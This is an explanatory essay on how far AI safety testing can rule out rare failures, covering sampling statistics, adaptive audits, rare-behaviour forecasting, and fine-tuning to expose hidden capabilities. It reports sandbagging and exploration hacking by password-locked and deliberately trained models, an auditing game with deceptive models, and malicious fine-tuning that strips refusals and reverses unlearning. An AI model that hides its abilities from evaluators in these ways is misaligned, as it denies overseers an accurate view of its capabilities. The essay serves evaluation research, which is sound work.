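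Outsiders have no access to this record. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is a smaller increase than I would expect from prompts several years old, and WildChat gives independent testers a workable way to test ordinary chat.

### How rare a failure testing can rule out

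Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes 2,995,731 independent trials without a failure. At that confidence level, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

A large developer can run three million short chats, but three million tasks that each take an AI agent hours would be much harder to run. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

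Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years. One failure is also not enough for a good estimate, so a proper test would take longer.

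Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls to 16 days. Language models come close to this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and needn't wait for users to type. However, a person or program has to judge whether each output is right, and Butler and Finelli observe that this often takes longer than producing it.

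They also examine the popular shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. If three such programs each fail once in a million runs, and a vote settles disagreements, two should fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by a safety filter's miss rate also assumes independence, but a request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too.

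### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a perfect run. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester began with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

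After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is therefore one half. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion failure-free hours. The formula also applies to conversations. After a million test conversations without a failure, a tester with no prior opinion should give about a 1% chance that the next 100 million will also have none.

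Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but most of the confidence then has to come from that knowledge rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe a tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only 1,000. In the simplest version of their formula, prior belief counts like failure-free hours already observed, so this tester needs to start with the equivalent of 999,000 hours, and the test changes the estimate by a tenth of one percent.

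A good record with earlier products does not justify a belief that strong. If n earlier products from the same process all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After four acceptable releases, that is five in six. Even this figure holds only if the fifth release resembles the first four, and AI developers usually release a new model because it differs from earlier ones.

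Engineers in other fields gain confidence in a product by testing it under greater stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is rarely possible with software, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. The results in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) support their argument. Broadwater borrowed the idea of stress testing and raised the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Three of the four models failed about as often as before, and the failure rate of the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, fell from about 8% to 3%.

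Later work takes more account of prior evidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a claim about a system without being certain of it. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, but has no view about how often it fails if that claim is wrong. The cautious assumption is that it would then fail every time. The risk of failure on the next use is therefore about 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the engineer's 1% doubt.

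In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer test runs possible, and that the weak point had become the test equipment and the method for judging outputs.

Grading errors are a serious weakness in AI testing. If a grader misses half of all failures, the tester needs six million clean results instead of three million. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, people will have to check about 300 false alarms in three million good answers. The measured gap between models also depends on what counts as a failure. In Broadwater's tests, Gemma 3n E4B failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B when only harmful answers counted, 11 times as often when any failure to refuse was added, and 2.5 times as often when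 gibberish was added as well.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that good engineering practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is a different claim from saying it has a particular low failure rate. A short program might be free of faults, but a large language model almost certainly isn't, because some prompt will make it go wrong. Its rate of certain failures could still be zero. For example, a model that lacks the knowledge to design a dangerous virus can't do so, whatever the prompt. To show that a model lacks this knowledge, a developer needs a good capability evaluation, and a larger sample of ordinary conversations would add very little.

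### Searching for failures

One failure confirmed by a red-teamer proves that the model can fail, and the developer doesn't need statistics to act on it. But finding many failures through red-teaming doesn't show that users will encounter them often.

A red-teaming search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate a model's failure rate, because red-teamers don't draw their prompts at random. Ten thousand unsuccessful attempts may all be variations on one type of trick, and a type nobody tried may still work.

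Williams and colleagues compared two sets of prompts for predicting how a model's misbehaviour would change after a release. One was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave, and the other was randomly drawn conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the random conversations did so 92% of the time.

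A random sample of last month's traffic will not include a prompt that an attacker spends this week perfecting. Once the prompt is published, thousands of people may use it, so its past frequency doesn't predict its future frequency. A developer therefore can't use a random sample without failures as evidence that the model will withstand attackers, or a failed attack as evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

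If a search finds a failure and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the earlier clean trials were trials of a different model and can't simply be counted towards the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

### Tests that change course

Many testers combine sampling and searching. They try a few cases, see where the model performs poorly, and test more in that area until they feel they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who build AI products often use only 10 to 50 cases.

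The usual error rates assume that the tester fixed the sample and the stopping point in advance. If a developer needs 299 passes in a row and starts a new run after each failed one, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing any single run, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Conversely, an auditor who recalculates the statistics after every case and stops as soon as they look significant will eventually reject an acceptable model.

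Anytime-valid methods prevent this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a model must answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every sizeable group of inputs, and the auditor suspects there is a group where it answers only 60% correctly. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3.

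Suppose the auditor's stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 4 after each wrong answer and by 2/3 after each right one. If the model really gets 90% right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the game is fair and the auditor can't expect to profit, whatever the stopping rule. The chance that a fair game ever turns 1 into 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore declare that the model has failed when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of failing a model that does get 90% right. Four wrong answers out of ten are enough, since 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ is about 22.5.

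The auditor may use all earlier results to decide which group to test next and when to stop. But the auditor must draw each case at random from that group, rather than handpicking the prompt most likely to cause a failure. The group must also make up a minimum share of all inputs, which was 5% in the experiments.

Zhou and colleagues have the auditor set a budget, which is the number of cases within which the search should reach a failing group if it will reach one at all. They prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out, so an audit can end early only if the model fails.

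A pass also applies only to the search strategy the auditor used. It extends to the whole model only if the budget is large and the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. In simulations with a weakness planted in chemistry questions, auditors who fixed their sampling in advance often passed the faulty model. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

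The method also worked on a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% overall, above the required 83%. But agreement within individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and the adaptive auditor learned to sample mostly from the weak ones. The system would probably have passed a test based on average agreement in a random sample.

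These savings disappear when failures are rare. If the limit is one failure in a million, a clean answer can multiply the stake by at most 1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶), so reaching 20 takes about three million clean answers, the same number as before.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass does not show how close a prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost always pass, but it is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a trillion.

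In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The forecast therefore uses only the top of the range. Each probability p becomes a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores the share of prompts above ψ should fall along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a fraction 1/n of prompts scores at least ψ, then

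log(1/n) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then cause the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

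The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written prompts for each. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both. To reduce the computation needed, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

Forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far outside it. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten.

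In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. Forecasts also worked fairly well for power-seeking and similar choices, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model acts on a real task.

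A failure can be likely overall even when each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were again more accurate than those from the simpler method.

The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight, which Jones and colleagues checked up to 90,000 prompts for this measure and expect to hold for billions. Butler and Finelli objected to this kind of extrapolation in 1993, because a method that is accurate where failures are common enough to observe may not be accurate where they are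 too rare to observe. I think the forecasts are good evidence for deployments a hundred times larger than the test, but much weaker evidence for deployments a million times larger.

Several groups have since worked on the same problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to measure the individual probabilities, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts would make 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that its rare failures can be forecast more accurately. The forecasts apply to the fine-tuned model, so they are useful only if the developer releases that model.

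A developer can also try to elicit a rare behaviour by optimising prompts or by fine-tuning the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues warn that the developer may find behaviour so rare that no user would encounter it, or may search in the wrong place and miss behaviour that users will encounter.

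## Fine-tuning a copy to measure what a model can do

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it. Another prompt might work, and even a tester who has tried a thousand prompts can't rule out a better one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Trying to get a model's best performance on a task is called elicitation, and it is hardest when the model is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on an evaluation. A developer could deliberately train a model to sandbag, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors, or a model could come to do it without anyone intending it.

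Fine-tuning avoids the search for the right prompt. The tester trains a copy of the model on the task, then measures how well the copy performs. To find out how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues made models with hidden abilities that they could measure. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what such a password-locked model can do. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and checked how much of that score the models regained.

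### The procedure and its typical errors

The tester starts by copying the weights. To get results before release, a developer may have to copy a version from shortly before the end of training. Running the same tests on that version and the finished model, without fine-tuning either, shows how far the two differ. The tester also keeps an untouched copy, because a score after fine-tuning means little without the score before it.

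Next, the tester needs either demonstrations, which are worked examples with correct answers, or a reward. In reinforcement learning, which uses a reward, the model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the best ones more likely.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning a password-locked model on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of its hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

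Poor demonstrations can lower the score. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true level, no matter how many examples they received. According to the researchers, this weakens an evaluation that Anthropic published in 2024, in which it fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a score levels off as the tester adds examples, the quality of the examples may be limiting it rather than the model's ability. This is a serious problem when a model may be better at the task than anyone who could write the demonstrations.

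Training with rewards requires only somebody who can recognise a good answer, but the model has to produce one now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce. In one version of the experiment, the researchers had a locked model attempt 640 problems each round and trained it on the 64 best attempts, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever produced correct solutions.

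When a reward fails in this way, the score never rises, just as if the model lacked the ability. A model could cause this failure by never making a good attempt during training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) call this exploration hacking and warn that it could keep reinforcement learning from revealing what a model can do. Adding some mediocre demonstrations can help. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, this often led to high scores in fewer steps than using a reward alone.

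The tester also decides how long to train and how strongly each example changes the weights. Results can vary widely between runs. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B five times after instructing it to underperform. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, so a tester who ran the training only once could have badly misjudged the model's ability.

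After training, the tester checks that the copy can still do other things, since a low score may mean training damaged the model. Taylor and colleagues trained several models to stop refusing requests, in the hope that this would also undo sandbagging. Refusals fell to almost zero, but the models also did considerably worse on most of the other tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) avoided such damage in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, where they removed refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss and kept its score on graduate-level science questions. A copy trained not to refuse is useful for measuring ability, but it no longer shows how willing the original is to help with a harmful request.

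Finally, the tester scores the copy on held-out tasks, which were not used in training or earlier rounds of development. Wallace and colleagues trained one copy on 264 hacking challenges, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and saved professional-level challenges for the final score. Because the copy could browse the web, they blocked sites with published solutions. If solutions leak into training, the gain shrinks or disappears on newly written tasks.

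Taylor and colleagues combined the last two steps by keeping whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation itself. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so chance probably accounts for some of the gains they report for both honest and sandbagging models.

### Easy locks and hard ones

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models in several subject areas, sometimes with a different password for each. Training on demonstrations from one locked area usually restored performance in the other locked areas too. Training on demonstrations from an area they had never locked helped much less.

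Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than those in password-locked models. The researchers trained these models to be especially good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. When they instead built the lock in from the start of training, in a small experiment with simple arithmetic-like functions, unlocking the models took two to four times as many examples, although the total was still small.

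A later benchmark, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), included password-locked models that were harder to unlock. They had been trained with circuit-breaking, which in this case scrambled their internal signals whenever the password was missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs without changing its weights, failed.

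### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding something, but Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a game in which the testers didn't. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the honest ones odd habits to attract suspicion. The testers had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then 80 more in which they could. A classification counted as correct if the testers were at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was.

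| Model | What it was | Testers' confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

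Without training the models, the testers classified only one of the five correctly. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging on most of the tasks. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it closely imitated a smaller model, down to the probability of each word. Yew was that smaller model with extra layers that did nothing, and the testers distrusted it because it performed worse than they expected for its size.

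With training, the testers classified two of the five models correctly. They trained repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped on one task after another, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The testers ran out of time before they could train Oak on a hacking challenge, the only kind of task on which it sandbagged. They trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking, and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

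After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, and its score rose by 35 percentage points. So one correct demonstration of the right task was enough to restore full performance in every sandbagging model. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and a small model that the testers knew to be honest gained 10 points on reasoning problems.

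The exercise used only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of testers, so it can't show how often such methods succeed in general. It does show that removing sandbagging can be easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluation task whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible advice for a developer that only wants to know how capable a model could be. But training also improved the honest models, so it is unclear what the higher score measures.

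### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, while training raised it by about 35. More than 20 points of the gain from training therefore came from something other than removing the lock. Training may have brought out ability that the password did not unlock, or the demonstration may have taught the model something.

In another task, tic-tac-toe, the demonstration clearly taught the models something. Their opponent was a program that always gave the same replies, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. After training, most of the models won or drew nearly every game. They had learned one sequence of moves, so these results are weak evidence of their ability to play.

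Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters for a decision about the original model. If the original already had the ability, a user might bring it out with a lucky prompt. Otherwise, users can't get it unless somebody trains the original further.

The training method doesn't settle whether fine-tuning created a capability or drew out one the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while a reward may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

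Accuracy before and after training doesn't settle it either, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same low score at first. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from its training examples. Just before the model trains on example i, they record ℓᵢ = −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is the number of bits needed to encode the answer using the model's own predictions, so it falls as the predictions improve. After n examples, they calculate

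EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where L is the average number of bits that the finished model needs for an answer it hasn't seen. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose two models are each trained on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits. One model drops to 0.2 bits after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The other drops after 500, so its EDL is 900 bits. Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both, but the first model probably had the ability already, and the second probably had to learn it.

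A low EDL isn't proof of a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, and that some early improvement comes from learning the format of the answers. The tic-tac-toe models also needed only one example. EDL also depends on the training method, so it is mainly useful for comparing models trained in the same way.

One control is to give a comparison model identical training. If a suspect model gains 30 points and a comparable honest model gains 10, about 20 points need another explanation. But comparable models are hard to find. The testers in the auditing game had only a small honest one, and a weak model may learn more from a demonstration than a strong one, or may be unable to use it at all. The ideal comparison would be the same model without the hidden ability, but testers normally don't have such a model.

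Another control is to limit the training, so that it is less likely to teach the model something new. The testers in the game used a single demonstration because they expected it to improve honest models less. A tester can also limit how many of a model's weights may change, an approach that Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explore in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. But training that is too limited may fail to remove a hard-to-remove lock. On multiple-choice questions, a tester who stopped after four examples would have missed much of what Greenblatt and colleagues' models could do.

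As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the same kind of poor answers that the models already gave while locked. Accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks. The models can hardly have learned to answer correctly from these examples, so the training probably weakened the lock.

A tester can also train the copy on one task and test it on an unrelated one. After training on a single science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at tic-tac-toe, though the demonstration could not have taught it either skill. But the small honest model also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. A programming example raised its score on reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as a reasoning example did. Oak, which sandbagged on one kind of task, hardly improved on unrelated tasks. A gain on an unrelated task is some evidence that the ability was already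 there, but the absence of a gain doesn't show that a model isn't sandbagging.

### Open weights and malicious fine-tuning

Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters much less when a developer publishes a model's weights. Outsiders can then train the model themselves, and an ability they can add cheaply is as dangerous as one that was there from the start. The altered copy is then an example of what people will be able to make from the release, as well as a stand-in for the released model, and the developer has to judge whether that is acceptable. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to a model that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service.

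The same reasoning appears in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which states that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. After release, OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match at the time.

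The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology copy scored above the human expert baseline. The copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the copy with o3, one of its closed models, which it had placed below its "High" capability level. A model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the copy beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

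The cybersecurity copy's gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and without hints it could not complete any of the attacks on simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Other ways of improving performance added no more than four points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

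OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues say that the near-final checkpoint they tested had similar capabilities to the final model. The extra training was extensive, so a small difference at the start probably mattered little. The margins of error are a bigger concern, because the cybersecurity copy scored only 3 points below o3 on the professional challenges and some of the margins were several points wide. This makes the ranking uncertain. The copy's failure on the simulated networks is stronger evidence that it was far from the High level.

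OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, which included DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Malicious training would probably have improved them too, so the comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what attackers could already get. But that conclusion covers only the added risk, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them standing out.

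The test may also have fallen short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and gave the model only simple tools. They also suggest that an attacker could restore some of the biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The results are good evidence about attackers who use methods like OpenAI's in 2025, but weaker evidence about later attackers, who will have better methods and the same published weights.

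### Gentler alterations

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which leaves plenty of room for teaching. Two methods from 2026 change much less.

Le and colleagues edit a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They record the activations when a model answers honestly and when it sandbags, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction v, scaled to length 1. For any activation h, the product h·v gives its position along that direction. They then replace h with

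h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where t* is the average position in honest answers. The edit removes the current position and substitutes the honest one, at about five places in the model. It writes in the same numbers whatever the question, so it can't supply answers. A large gain is therefore much better evidence of a hidden ability than the same gain from fine-tuning.

This method recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy that the lock had hidden in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. The same edit along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

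The experiments also suggest why earlier attempts at steering failed. In one model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it answered honestly. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way, to roughly +30, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered about a quarter of the hidden accuracy. Earlier methods added a fixed push to the activations, which has little effect if it stops short of the threshold.

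Niyigaba and colleagues work on attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. They look for groups of heads whose activity normally varies together, and switch off the heads whose links to their group weaken most when the model sandbags. In a second version, they train a small adjustment to those heads and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives accuracy on a general knowledge test for two models told to answer wrongly.

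| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 24% | 27% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 16% | 73% |
| Random noise added to all weights | 33% | 56% |
| Selected heads switched off | 53% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 68% | 64% |
| Small trained adjustment to selected heads | 71% | 70% |

Switching off the heads adds nothing to the model, so the accuracy this recovers was very probably there already. The small trained adjustment did slightly better than fine-tuning, and its results varied much less between runs. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than every alteration on Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B worse. A tester should therefore try methods that take little compute first, but not rely on them.

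In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests on two password-locked Mistral models, fine-tuning reached average accuracies of only 18% to 39%, compared with about 52% for the small adjustment, but Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered nearly everything. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Outperforming fine-tuning on four examples doesn't establish that the small adjustment would outperform fine-tuning at its best.

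The activation edit works poorly on circuit-broken models. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, the edit recovered none of the hidden accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the edit seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the model's preferred answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the edit had actually recovered 35%. A tester who scores only the letters could badly overestimate what such an edit has restored.

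Both methods also need a sample of the model behaving honestly, which is easy to get in an experiment with a known password. When Le and colleagues built their edit without the password, it recovered only about 28% of the hidden accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge. The sample also has to involve the same kind of sandbagging, because a direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing when the underperformance came from fine-tuning. Nobody has yet shown that either method works on a model that began sandbagging on its own.

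Adding random noise to the weights needs no honest sample and may disrupt sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. Taylor and colleagues tried this after their game. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% of its starting value on tasks where a model sandbagged and 4% where it didn't, a difference too small to rely on.

The activation edit matches fine-tuning on simple locks that researchers built themselves, and it makes a good control for fine-tuning. If it recovers most of the gain that fine-tuning produced, the model almost certainly had the ability already. If it fails, the tester learns little, because the edit may not work on that kind of lock. For a model with public weights, the developer still needs full fine-tuning, since attackers can teach the model whatever it lacks.

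## Carrying a result from the altered copy back to the released model

A fine-tuned copy of a model shows directly what outsiders could make from the weights if the developer publishes them. If the developer keeps the weights private, users never interact with the copy, so its results matter only for what they imply about the released model.

A tester who reports a pass on the copy therefore needs to state what that result implies about the released model and give evidence that the rule holds. The tester can treat the copy's score as an upper limit on what any prompt could get from the released model, a pattern researchers have observed in experiments. Alternatively, the tester can use the copy only to produce rare harmful answers quickly, then correct for how much rarer they are in the released model to get the chance of a harmful answer to one particular prompt.

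### The copy's score as an upper limit

A floor that holds three times its expected load will also hold the expected load. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose a similar test for AI models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Searching for prompts gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because somebody may later find a better prompt. If altering the model always brought out at least as much capability as the best prompt, a low score on the altered copy would mean that the released model would also score low with any prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet.

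Unlike loads on a floor, attacks on a model have no natural order. Mathematics alone can't show that a short fine-tuning run is a stronger attack than an ingenious prompt, so Che and colleagues had to compare such attacks by experiment.

They tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology that could help somebody build a weapon. Training a model to lose specific knowledge is called unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions of the model during each training run, and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts, and six altered the model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or disturbing its internal signals. A multiple-choice biology test measured how much of the knowledge came back.

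On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks, and often much more. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. Under the best prompt attack, the most successful version from each of the eight unlearning methods answered only 27% to 39% correctly. Under the best alteration, the versions from seven of the eight methods answered 57% to 71% correctly.

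The models probably had the hazardous knowledge all along. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and so little training could hardly have taught a model that knowledge.

As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own prompt attack, which it did not disclose to most of the other researchers. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The drop from 64 to 60 matters because the upper limit is supposed to cover attacks the tester doesn't know about.

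### Why the pattern is not a guarantee

All 65 models descend from one original, and versions saved from the same training run have a lot in common. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their data points are not independent, so 64 out of 65 doesn't mean the limit holds 98% of the time. Counting eight methods may be fairer than counting 65 models. Even eight independent cases with no exceptions would only rule out an exception rate of 31% or more, at 95% confidence. They would also be weak evidence about models from other families.

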